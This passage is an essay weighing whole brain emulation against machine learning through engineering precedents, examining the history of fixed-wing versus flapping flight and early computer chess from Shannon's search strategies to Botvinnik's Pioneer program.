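# Engineered designs against biological imitation: what flight, chess, speech and vision suggest about brain emulation

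## Brain emulation and the argument from engineering precedents

Whole brain emulation (emulation, for short) is software that reproduces what a brain does by modelling its parts and their connections, using a scan of a real brain. Nobody has yet built a faithful one, even for a worm. Researchers are interested in it as a tool for neuroscience and medicine, a way of preserving particular people, and a route to intelligent machines. Many people doubt that it will ever be worth the effort, often because of an analogy with flight. Few people build aeroplanes with flapping wings, because engineers found easier ways to fly. Likewise, they argue, few people will copy brains once engineers have easier ways to make machines think, and machine learning looks like the easier way.

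Tim Tyler states this view clearly in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*. He predicts that other kinds of intelligent machine will arrive well before emulation becomes feasible, and that emulation will then attract about as much interest as flapping aeroplanes do now. He points out that engineers did not learn to fly by scanning birds. They learned from birds that flight was possible and took some inspiration from them, but worked out the details themselves. He adds that nobody scanned a kidney to design a water filter, or a beaver's dam to design the Hoover Dam, and that submarines do not look much like fish. He is arguing specifically against the idea that scanning a person's brain and running it on a computer will produce intelligent machines before anything else does. He has little objection to people studying the brain for clues.

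The argument is appealing partly because it extrapolates from the record of engineering, so nobody has to estimate how hard either project is. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Lake and colleagues, quotes a version from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which argues for closer ties between neuroscience and AI, gives "the usual refrain" as *Engineers don't study birds to build better planes*. In *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019), the AI researcher Dileep George likewise reports that people often cite aeroplanes, which don't flap their wings, as a reason to ignore biology. The 2019 and 2022 papers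 dispute this lesson but treat it as the ordinary view in their field.

### What an emulation would involve

The definition that most later work builds on comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their idea is to scan one particular brain very finely and to build from the scan a software model faithful enough to behave essentially as the original does. They separate this from simulation. A simulation reproduces outward results by whatever means; an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. In their notation a system has a state x, which changes at each step by a rule f that depends on the inputs I, and which yields outputs O through a function g:

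x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f when each state of one system is paired with a state of the other. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so no model could track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

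Brain emulation faces two separate obstacles, which the LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026) calls scanning and functionalization.

Scanning means recording which neurons in a particular brain connect to which, through what synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and how strongly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, djbinder estimates that the wiring of one brain amounts to about two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. An instrument has to resolve details of around 15 nanometres to pick out single synapses, and no existing method comes near that in a living brain. Laboratories instead work on dead tissue, using a procedure that destroys the brain. They fix the tissue chemically, then either slice it into sections some 30 nanometres thick for an electron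 microscope or swell it with a gel until a light microscope can show the synapses. Software then traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) found complete wiring maps, called connectomes, only for small organisms such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped at this level of detail was about one cubic millimetre, in which people had fully checked 104 neurons out of some 16,000 cells.

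Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons compute and change, which a wiring map does not supply. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explained why in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), written after a new connectome of the male fruit fly set off a craze for online demonstrations in which "fly brains" played video games. A connectome is essentially a table in which each entry, A<sub>ij</sub>, is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The table leaves out how strong a synapse is, how much current it passes, how long the signal takes, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Modellers have to guess these values, borrow them from the literature or fit them to data.

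The fly model also shows that a simulation with guessed settings can reproduce some real brain activity. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in a simulated fly brain the same settings, and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons, the activity that spread through the network matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the project lead of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*. But most of the virtual brain stayed inactive, and the model did not fly, learn or sing. Mineault says of the video-game demonstrations that "we have not uploaded flies".

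The rules for how neural connections change are harder to work out than the rules for signalling. Biophysicists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. But synapses also strengthen and weaken over seconds to hours, and the brain grows new ones and prunes others over days to weeks. Less is known about each longer timescale, in djbinder's account, and most existing models keep the connections fixed, so they can process a signal but cannot form a memory. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, propose to fill in part of the missing knowledge with machine learning. Laboratories would image pieces of tissue in molecular detail and measure the electrical behaviour of the same pieces. A model trained on these pairs would then predict the behaviour of other tissue from images alone. The paired data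 do not yet exist at the scale or in the form the method needs.

Nobody would need to know how the whole brain produces thought, if Sandberg and Bostrom are right. Their central hypothesis is that a full inventory of the low-level parts, plus the local rules that update them, is enough. (The economist Robin Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new computer without understanding the program, a comparison that Tyler rejects.)

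Training a neural network is very different from emulating a brain. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with weights that encode nothing useful, choose a task such as predicting the next word of a text, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples to reduce the errors. The data and the task determine the final weights, and no unit has to correspond to a neuron. In an emulation, the equivalent numbers would come from one person's brain tissue. Training on brain data does not by itself produce an emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The scanners will record blood flow and magnetic fields, far too coarsely to show a synapse,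 so the weights of the "twin" will come from training rather than from measured synapses.

### Degrees of imitation and kinds of cost

Engineers can follow biology more or less closely. The closest approach is to copy the mechanism, which means reproducing a biological system's parts and how they interact. The small drones in *Biological Engineering* (2025) do this with flapping wings that mimic the biomechanics of animal flight. Engineers can also borrow a principle, taking one idea from biology and designing the rest freely. The fixed wing is an example, as George traces the idea that flight does not require flapping to people who watched eagles soar on rising air. Finally, engineers can match only the function, as with a water filter, which does part of a kidney's job without resembling a kidney.

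Emulation would copy the mechanism. Functional engineering means designing a system to perform a task without requiring it to work the way the biological original does, and it covers both of the looser degrees. It includes machine learning, even though the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections, used in artificial neural networks, came from the brain.

"Cheaper" can refer to any of three costs. Development cost (D) is the cost of getting the first working example, including research. Making cost (M) is the cost of each further example. Running cost (R) is the cost of an hour of use once the system exists. For emulation, the search for the rules of neurons would fall mostly under development. djbinder expects it to be closer to a one-time expense for the whole field, because most differences between individuals lie in their wiring. The scan falls under making, since every new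 person needs one. Computing hardware accounts for most of the running cost. Schons estimates that the first map of a mouse brain would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each further map in the tens of millions, assuming that software takes over nearly all the checking. Later maps would cost less largely because a laboratory buys its microscopes only once.

If developers make n examples and each runs for t hours, the total cost per example is

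C = D/n + M + R·t

One design undercuts another if, and only if, it serves the same purpose at a lower C.

Which design is cheaper depends on n and t, as an invented example shows. Suppose design A costs $1,000,000 to develop, $1,000 to make and $1 an hour to run, while design B costs $10,000 to develop, $5,000 to make and $3 an hour to run. If developers make ten of each, A costs $101,000 per machine plus $1 an hour and B costs $6,000 plus $3 an hour, so B is cheaper until each machine has run for 47,500 hours. If they make a thousand of each, A costs $2,000 per machine plus $1 an hour and B costs $5,010 plus $3 an hour, so A is cheaper from the start.

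Because an emulation is software, a laboratory could make a thousand copies of one person from a single scan, but it would have to scan each additional person separately.

Arrival time also matters, although t doesn't capture it because t measures only hours of use. Tyler's claim is mainly about which technology arrives first. A technology that arrives after most buyers have settled on something else will sell fewer units, so each unit bears a larger share of D.

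### The argument in four premises

Tyler does not set his reasoning out in steps. A version that covers the usual precedents, and that makes its assumptions visible, goes like this:

1. In flight, chess, speech recognition and computer vision, functional designs reached useful performance sooner or more cheaply than imitations of the biological original.
2. These cases are a fair guide to what happens when engineers can either imitate nature or design freely.
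3. Machine learning stands to brain emulation as those functional designs stood to those imitations.
4. What people want from emulation is a capability.

Conclusion: machine learning will undercut brain emulation.

This is an argument by analogy, so its premises are meant to make the conclusion likely, not certain. Premise 1 is a matter of historical record, but the "or" in it allows for very different outcomes. A design can arrive sooner but cost more to run, or be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so one has to establish which happened in each case. Premise 2 concerns the choice of examples, and Tyler's kidneys, dams and submarines are meant to suggest that flight is no exception.

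Premise 3 extends the comparison from wings to minds, and some supporters of emulation also find it natural. Schons, who wants to see brain emulations built, compares language models to aeroplanes, with their jet engines and metal frames, and the brain models of neuroscience to attempts at reproducing the bird. In terms of this analogy, he thinks the field is only now getting close to modelling basic wing flapping, and only in a constant wind.

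Premise 4 is about demand. Someone who wants a disease cured or a program written has a capability target, an aim met by anything that performs the task well enough. Tyler thinks the most important customers have this kind of target. He argues that the organisations best placed to fund intelligent machines, including search engine companies, hedge funds and the US National Security Agency, typically want superhuman abilities and have no use for a human-sized agent. Other people have a specific-mind target, which can be met only by one particular person or something sufficiently like that person. Sandberg and Bostrom list back-up copies of people and "digital immortality" among the reasons for pursuing emulation, and their success criteria reflect the difference between the two targets. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, while an "individual"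 emulation also retains most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned.

djbinder makes the most detailed recent case for the conclusion, and it includes this distinction. Arguing mainly from running costs, djbinder judges that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work, even after developers have compressed them into smaller networks. That judgment covers only cognitive work. On this account, any remaining case for emulation has to rest on a need for a human in particular: a specific person's identity, values, or way of reflecting.

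## Flight: aeroplanes, birds and machines with flapping wings

Flight is the precedent people cite most often, so it is a natural first test of premise 1, the claim that functional designs reached useful performance sooner or more cheaply than imitations did. The test compares the aeroplane, a functional design with fixed wings and a propeller, with the ornithopter, an imitation that flies by flapping its wings.

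### Separating lift from thrust

A flapping wing both holds a bird up and drives it forward, and early designers tried to copy it. In the Middle Ages, a few people put on wings of wood and feathers and jumped from towers. Leonardo da Vinci later sketched a machine whose pilot would lie on a plank and work two large wings with levers and pedals. *The Achievement of Flight*, the opening chapter of a NASA history of aerodynamics, attributes much of the delay in achieving human flight to the belief that people had to imitate birds, since the materials for something like a hang glider had existed for thousands of years. In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), George Cayley gave an anatomical reason for the failures: a bird's chest muscles supply more than two-thirds of its muscular strength, while the muscles a man could use to flap strapped-on wings make up perhaps a tenth of his mass.

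In 1799, according to History of Information, the English baronet Cayley separated the means of thrust from the means of lift and designed a machine with a fixed wing, a cross-shaped tail, and paddles to push it along. Earlier designers had pictured a single organic system, like a bird, that did everything together. In 1804 Cayley launched a model glider, about a metre long, with a fixed wing and a tail.

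He still got the fixed wing from birds. Cayley begins his analysis with large birds that, once they are up to speed, hold their wings still and skim along a level path. The air presses on such a wing at right angles to its surface. Cayley split that force into an upward part, equal to the bird's weight W, and a backward part D, which slows the bird down. If the wing makes an angle θ with the path, then

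D = W × tan θ

Cayley applied this to a man and machine weighing 200 pounds together, with 200 square feet of wing at an angle of six degrees. D comes to about 21 pounds. He based the speed on the rook, which has about a square foot of wing per pound of weight and skims at about 35 feet per second. If one ignores the drag of the body, anything that drives the machine forward at that speed with a force of 21 pounds will therefore keep it up, whether it is a rope, a propeller or a paddle. Cayley had copied the bird's still wing without requiring the wing to provide thrust as well.

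Providing the push was harder. Cayley thought flight needed only an engine that gave more power for its weight than muscle does, and he expected one soon, but his own figures show that it was far off. A force of 21 pounds at 35 feet per second takes about 1.3 horsepower. The light steam engine he proposed would have weighed about 160 pounds per horsepower, including an hour's coal and water. Scaled up to 1.3 horsepower, it would have outweighed the man and the machine together. He called the estimate rough, and a larger wing would have lowered the power required, but he never found a suitable engine and spent much of the next four decades on balloons and airships.

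### Lilienthal and the Wrights

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal imitated birds more closely. His 1889 book, *Bird Flight as the Basis of Aviation*, set out twenty years of experiments on bird flight and the force of air on wings. In one, he used pedals to flap a pair of wings and see how much they could lift. The Lilienthal Guide's *The flapping-wing-apparatus of Altwigshagen near Anklam* reports that at full effort he managed 40 kilograms, which is well short of a man's weight.

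Otto Lilienthal flew gliders with fixed, curved wings from 1891, and by 1894 he was covering more than 800 feet at a time. He took the principle of the curved wing from birds. He took the construction, a skin stretched over ribs, from the bat because it was easy to build and fold away, as the Otto Lilienthal Museum explains.

Lilienthal always meant to go back to flapping. The Otto Lilienthal Museum's *Otto Lilienthal's (Aeronautical) Bibliography* records an 1893 article in which he argued that propellers, unlike flapping wings, are incompatible with soaring. The same year he finished a two-horsepower, 20-kilogram engine to flap a glider's wings. Neither of his two powered flapping machines succeeded, and he died after a glider crash in 1896. He borrowed a principle from birds for lift but copied their mechanism for thrust, and only the lift worked, though he might have got further with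 flapping had he lived.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Ohio, also started from birds. A passage printed with Orville Wright's *How We Made the First Flight* traces their interest to a book on ornithology that they read in 1899. They adopted the fixed, curved wing from Lilienthal and Octave Chanute, an American engineer who built gliders, but thought balance was still missing. Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body, and in five years he had spent only about five hours in the air. In the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), Wilbur described how buzzards recover when a gust tips them over. They twist the tip of one wing up and the other down, and the air turns them level again. He planned to give his glider the same ability, by a method that became known as wing warping. The brothers took the principle from the buzzard but devised their own mechanism,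 which, according to the Library of Congress's *The Wrights*, came from twisting a box that had held a bicycle tube.

The Wright brothers were selective about which birds to learn from. Buzzards hold their wings in a shallow V, and most earlier experimenters had copied this shape because a machine with such wings rights itself in calm air. Wilbur Wright's *Observations on Soaring* (1900) records that buzzards have more trouble balancing in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold their wings level. The Wrights dropped the V and, at first, left off the tail, but they later had to add a movable rudder because warping the wings could swing the glider the wrong way.

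The Wright brothers' gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced far less lift than expected from the published tables, in one test about a third as much. *The Early History of the Airplane* attributes this to several errors. The brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, the standard figure for air pressure was at least 20 per cent too large, and Lilienthal's value for a curved wing at three degrees was nearly 50 per cent too large. They decided to trust only their own measurements, and tested nearly 50 wing shapes in a wind tunnel at every 2.5 degrees from zero to 45. The results confirmed Lilienthal's discovery that curved wings outperform flat ones, but corrected his numbers.

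The Wrights did not base their propeller directly on birds. They hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but the engineers had only rules of thumb. After months of argument, the brothers worked out how to treat a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, which let them use their tables for wings. Their first propellers converted 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than those of two better-funded rivals, Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley. In December 1903 the finished machine flew for 12 seconds and, later the same day, for 59 seconds. The Wrights took until September 1905 to fix the remaining balance problems.

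The Wrights paid for their work themselves, and they describe the early expense as no more than they could afford for recreation. Maxim, whose machine also had fixed wings, had spent $100,000 before he gave up. Fixed wings therefore did not guarantee that a project would be cheap or successful.

### Did engines decide the date?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, draws on this history in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He is replying to people who expect transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) to be a long way off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He imagines a debate between Shorty and Longs. Shorty thinks human-level AI will follow within a few years once developers can train a neural network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Longs replies by listing things brains do that nobody knows how to reproduce.

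Kokotajlo then moves the same debate to the late 1800s. Shorty predicts that flying machines will arrive within a few years of motors matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs objects that nobody yet understands how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds.

To see who would have been right, Kokotajlo had an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures for historical engines. Their graph shows the engines' power-to-weight ratio rising over the years and reaching that of bird muscle at about the time of the first powered flight. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, while engines determined in which decade it happened, because extra power makes the design problem easier. He suggests that with motors 100 times as powerful for their weight, a crude frame with helicopter rotors on its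 tips would have flown, and somebody would have built one even without the Wrights.

Kokotajlo lists several gaps in the data. He and Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines. For most steam engines they had only the weight of the whole locomotive, so the graph understates those engines' power-to-weight ratios. The figure for bird muscle comes from one species. In his favour, Kokotajlo chose power-to-weight as the key variable before he had the data, and Cayley had chosen it in 1809. Still, the graph contains only one threshold and one invention, so it can't show that crossing the threshold caused the invention.

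In a 1901 lecture included in *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wilbur Wright said that builders already knew how to make adequate wings and engines. By his account, a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground in 1893, but it crashed because its operators could not balance or steer it. Several builders had made motors that weighed about nine pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' 1903 motor gave 12 horsepower, and at the 200-pound limit they had set, it would have weighed nearly 17 pounds per horsepower. Better engines than theirs therefore probably existed two years before they flew.

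Wilbur's judgement of what remained to be done was imperfect, since he thought six horsepower would be enough and was only beginning to discover how bad the wing data were. But if he was roughly right about the engines, power stopped being the main obstacle about ten years before 1903. The lack of a good enough engine would then explain why nobody flew an aeroplane in 1850, but by 1893 the main obstacle would have been balance. A fair amount of Kokotajlo's claim would still hold, since he claims it is accurate only to within about a decade.

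His other main claim is that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs when a simple, wasteful one would work. Even if a very simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain could match human abilities, evolution would not have produced it, because a brain that size would use ten times the energy and make birth harder. A longer childhood for learning would expose the young to more predators and accidents, so some behaviour evolved as instinct instead. Natural selection already acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so small refinements require almost nothing extra. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to keep an animal's goals directed at reproduction and add little to its abilities.

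On this view, finding that the brain has some intricate and important property X is almost no evidence of how hard AI will be to build. To argue from X that AI will be hard, someone has to show that AI needs X and that developers won't soon find a way to get it. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument about learning from few examples, which people do much better than the neural networks of 2021. He does not endorse it, and suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about the energy efficiency of birds.

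If Kokotajlo is right, designers have an advantage over anyone who copies, because they can leave out whatever the task doesn't need. Someone who copies a brain has to reproduce the refinements as well, at least until researchers learn which of them are dispensable. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence for this, and would like to see a more thorough study of other cases in which people designed something with an obvious biological counterpart, to find out whether flight was typical.

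### Aeroplanes against birds

Birds remain remarkably efficient. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines on two measures. The first is distance per unit of energy. The second multiplies that distance by the mass in flight, which gives heavy flyers credit for the weight they carry. Some of the results are:

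| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |

The 747 shows how the measures are calculated. Fernandez (2020) takes its fuel consumption as 10.77 kilograms per kilometre. At 44 megajoules per kilogram, the aircraft uses 474 megajoules per kilometre, so it travels 0.0021 metres per kilojoule. Multiplying this by its mass, which ranges from 183,523 kilograms empty to 396,893 kilograms at maximum take-off weight, gives 0.39 to 0.83 kg·m/J.

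By that measure, the albatross is about two to eight times as efficient as the jumbo jet and at least 20 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer. For distance alone, the best animal beats the best machine by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000, but that comparison is between a butterfly and a model aeroplane, and it strongly favours anything tiny. *Flights of wonder*, a short post announcing the results, sums them up as "Evolution mostly won." AI Impacts treats the results as weak evidence about what either side could achieve, because the sample is small and neither the animals nor the machines were optimised solely for energy efficiency.

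Aeroplanes surpass birds in carrying capacity and speed. A 747 can carry over 200 tonnes of fuel, people and cargo, and it cruises at around 900 kilometres an hour. An albatross weighs about ten kilograms and flies at a small fraction of that speed. For people who wanted to cross an ocean quickly with their luggage, these advantages mattered more than the bird's lower energy use per kilogram.

None of this tests premise 1, however, because the premise compares a functional design with an *imitation* of the original, and the albatross is the original. An engineer in 1900 could build a machine with fixed or flapping wings but could not build an albatross, so the relevant comparison is between aeroplanes and ornithopters. Similarly, a living brain may use far less energy than a language model, but that does not settle whether the model would undercut an emulation, because the emulation would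 also run on computers.

### Aeroplanes against ornithopters

Small ornithopters flew before aeroplanes carried anyone. French inventors built flapping models powered by rubber bands in the 1870s, and from 1884 the Australian Lawrence Hargrave made scores more. Carrying a person proved much harder. In 1902 E. P. Frost built a flapping machine large enough for a pilot, but it did not fly. In 1942, more than twenty years after aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic, Adalbert Schmid flew 900 metres in Munich in an ornithopter powered by his own muscles. He later stayed up for as long as 15 minutes after fitting a small motorcycle engine.

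Later attempts at flight with flapping wings still fell short of aeroplanes. In 2006 a piloted, engine-powered ornithopter from the University of Toronto flew for 14 seconds with the help of a jet engine and then crashed. In 2010 another Toronto machine, the pedal-powered Snowbird, flew 145 metres after a car towed it into the air.

Aeroplanes reached useful performance sooner than flapping machines, and very probably at a lower development cost, though nobody has added up the costs of each approach. The gap since 1903 is partly due to funding, because investors had little reason to back flapping machines once fixed wings worked. But flapping had a long head start before then, and Lilienthal, who knew as much about wings as anyone of his time, tried both approaches and succeeded only with fixed wings.

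The clearest figures on power use come from small robots. *Embodied Intelligence for Sustainable Flight* (2025), which presents a robot that soars on rising air, reports that propeller craft need 100 to 250 watts per kilogram and that flapping robots, which it describes as mechanically complex, need up to 500. The comparison also depends on the wing's size and speed. Engineers account for both with the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its stickiness and is low for small, slow wings. According to *Data-Driven Discovery and Formulation Refines the Quasi-Steady Model of Flapping-Wing Aerodynamics* (2025), spinning wings hover more efficiently than flapping ones at Reynolds numbers above about 100, which covers all but very small insects. Flapping may still be better in forward flight, where an animal can glide between strokes, and in sharp manoeuvres, because a flapping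 wing can move in more ways than a rotor.

*A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) makes a stronger claim for flapping at very small scales. Flapping wings can exploit brief swirls and surges in the air that add lift, while fixed wings and rotors lose efficiency as the Reynolds number falls. But a 26-gram robot is far above the range in which flapping might be better for hovering according to the 2025 paper, so its advantages are more likely to be in agility.

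Flapping is also useful when one machine has to work in both air and water. Engineers at EPFL in Switzerland and MIT built a robot that flies, dives, swims and takes off again with the same pair of wings. *Robot bird swims underwater then flies away* (2026) reports that it weighs under 300 grams, cost about $300 and is, according to the team, the first bird-sized machine to complete that cycle by flapping alone. The engineers intend it partly as a research instrument. They can swap its wings and tail for different sizes to study how diving birds move between air and water, according to sUAS News' *A flapping robot swims and flies like a diving bird* (2026). A propeller drone, however cheap, would be useless for this because the research is about flapping.

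Aeroplanes are cheaper than ornithopters for transport, but some buyers want a machine that resembles a bird. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport has used a mechanical hawk since 2008 to frighten birds away from aircraft. For hobbyists, Coxworth (2026), in *Remote-control eagle flies by flapping its wings and soaring*, describes a radio-controlled eagle on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter with a wingspan of 1.6 metres, a flight time of 15 minutes and a price of $799, and concedes that a customer could buy a model aeroplane instead.

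### How birdlike is an aeroplane?

Some people draw the opposite lesson from flight. They count the aeroplane as a success for imitation because it has wings and its inventors studied birds. They note that it looks very much like a bird when compared with the airship, which had been flying for about fifty years by 1903 and takes nothing from birds in its design, since it floats on a gas lighter than air.

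Distinguishing degrees of imitation resolves most of the disagreement. The ornithopter copies the bird's mechanism, the aeroplane borrows some of its principles, and the airship matches only its function. The aeroplane's intermediate approach prevailed. Aeroplanes use the still wing that Cayley saw on skimming birds and the curved wing section that Lilienthal measured, and the first successful one steered by a technique that Wilbur Wright had seen buzzards use. Aeroplanes do not flap or have feathers, and they produce lift and thrust with separate parts.

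This history fits Tyler's view that engineers took ideas from birds without copying them. It gives less support to the AI researchers who cite aeroplanes as a reason to ignore biology. When the Wrights turned to the wind tunnel in 1901, they had already built the buzzard's method of balancing into two gliders, and they kept it in the machine that flew in 1903. The textbook version, in which they succeeded by giving up birds for wind tunnels, has the order of events right but leaves out this borrowing from birds.

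## Chess: search against the imitation of masters

According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, people first took up computer chess for insight into the human mind. That makes chess a closer precedent for brain emulation than flight is, since the process to be imitated was thinking. Some programmers tried to make a computer choose moves the way masters seemed to. Others relied on the computer's ability to calculate quickly, and in 1997 a machine of this kind beat the world champion.

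### Shannon's two strategies

Both approaches appear in one early paper, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950). The paper starts from the fact that no machine can calculate chess to the end. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves in a typical game, there are around 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play. A computer that checked a million of them a second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

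A program therefore has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon suggested a scoring rule based on common maxims of play. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. A side loses half a point for each weakness such as an isolated pawn, and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move it has. The program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on, and scores the positions where it stops. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.

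Shannon's type A program follows every line to the same depth. His type B program follows only the moves that look promising and continues each line until the position is quiet, with no captures or checks pending. Strong players search selectively too. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had shown positions to masters and asked them to think aloud. In the example Shannon gives, the master considered 16 lines and 44 positions in all.

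Simple arithmetic shows why selection looked necessary. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, puts the average number of legal moves at about 35. A human player would consider only about five of them, according to *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, an essay on the history of Shannon's two strategies. The number of final positions a program has to score then grows as follows, where a half-move is a move by one side:

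| Depth in half-moves | Every legal move | Five moves per position | Every legal move, with ideal alpha-beta pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 25 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 15,625 | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | 390,625 | 3,001,249 |

At a millionth of a second per position, which Shannon considered very optimistic, a type A program would need 31 minutes to look three moves ahead for each side. A program that considered only five moves in each position would need about a sixtieth of a second to look equally far ahead.

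Shannon expected a type B program to play a fairly strong game, but he did not propose to "design the strategy in our own image". He considered computers fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he thought they should calculate more than people do, with some selection to limit the number of variations they examined.

### How alpha-beta pruning changed the sum

By 1958 programmers knew of alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip many lines of play without changing the answer. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it level at worst. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines wins the program's queen. It can drop B at once, because B is already worse than A whatever the other replies lead to.

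The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it always happens to try the best one first, then with W moves per position and a depth of D half-moves it has to score only

W<sup>⌈D/2⌉</sup> + W<sup>⌊D/2⌋</sup> − 1

positions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. For six half-moves that comes to 35³ + 35³ − 1, or 85,749, and the 31 minutes shrink to less than a tenth of a second. Put another way, the program can look almost twice as far ahead in the same time.

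Real programs don't always guess the best move first, but they can get close with simple tricks, such as starting with a move that refuted a similar line. Regan estimates that good ordering reduces the 30 to 40 legal moves to the equivalent of about six. So a rule that contains no chess knowledge narrowed the search nearly as much as a human player's sense of which five moves are worth considering.

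A selective program can also use alpha-beta pruning to search deeper still, but it may discard the right move. In the essay's example, a program's guesses include the right move four times out of five. A type B program that throws the other moves away will blunder about once every five moves, while a type A program with the same guesses will still find the right move but take longer.

Chess 3.6, a type B program, had an unbeaten record. In a passage quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, its programmers recall expecting their luck to end in "ridiculous, humiliating blunders" and compare the program to a dinosaur. After about 1970 the best programs mainly used type A search.

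### Botvinnik's Pioneer

Mikhail Botvinnik seemed ideal for the job of making a computer play like a master. He had held the world championship for almost 15 years, had trained as an electrical engineer, and had taught two later champions, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. From about 1970 he led development of a program called Pioneer. Two members of the project, Reznitsky and Chudakoff (1990), describe it as an attempt to follow the techniques masters use to score positions, order moves and decide which lines to abandon. Pioneer grouped the pieces into "chains" according to their goals and their possible paths to those goals.

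Botvinnik's method worked on some very hard positions. It found the bishop and knight sacrifices with which he had beaten José Raúl Capablanca in 1938, a combination that took 12 moves to work. Fritz II, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s, missed it. But the method failed on easy positions. According to *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, a colleague remembered Botvinnik's frustration when the program attacked a weakness but overlooked a checkmate in two moves. The programmers added a special case for that, and the program then failed to take an undefended piece. After they fixed that, something else went wrong. Botvinnik was used to explaining chess to very good players, who don't need to be told to look for a checkmate in two moves.

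Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a strong player, was harsher. His *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style* accuses Botvinnik of "manicuring", or adjusting a program until it does well on a few chosen examples. Berliner had never seen a published game by Pioneer. Botvinnik had set 60 problems for his future program, but his 1984 book gave Pioneer's solution to only one, a pawn ending that the top programs of the day could solve in seconds. The analysis contained just 28 positions, and in one line a pawn captured the enemy king.

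In a 1993 article Botvinnik presented another analysis by his program and remarked that this was truly how a master works at the board. The program had stopped at a position it evaluated as safe for White, although Black could win with a queen check on the next move, an error that a footnote attributed to a bug.

Berliner had reasons to be unfair to Botvinnik. His article is openly angry, and he complains that funders took Botvinnik seriously, to the detriment of researchers like himself. But he had himself written selective programs in the human style, and he calls Botvinnik's 1970 book on the subject magnificent. Two of the project's own members, Reznitsky and Chudakoff, also support part of his case. They concede that Pioneer was too slow for tournament conditions, though they maintain that it selected moves as a highly rated player would.

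Tournament games would have tested that. For the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, Botvinnik was offered a machine 100 times faster than the ones he had been using, and an expenses-paid trip two weeks early to prepare his program. According to Berliner, he refused, and no program of his ever entered a major tournament.

Berliner also argues that planning can't replace search. He estimates that a program would need 20 pages of special code to judge one of Botvinnik's positions correctly without searching, when a search of about 20 more positions would probably have been enough. Chess contains many thousands of such situations, so a programmer could never anticipate them all.

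### Chaos against Belle

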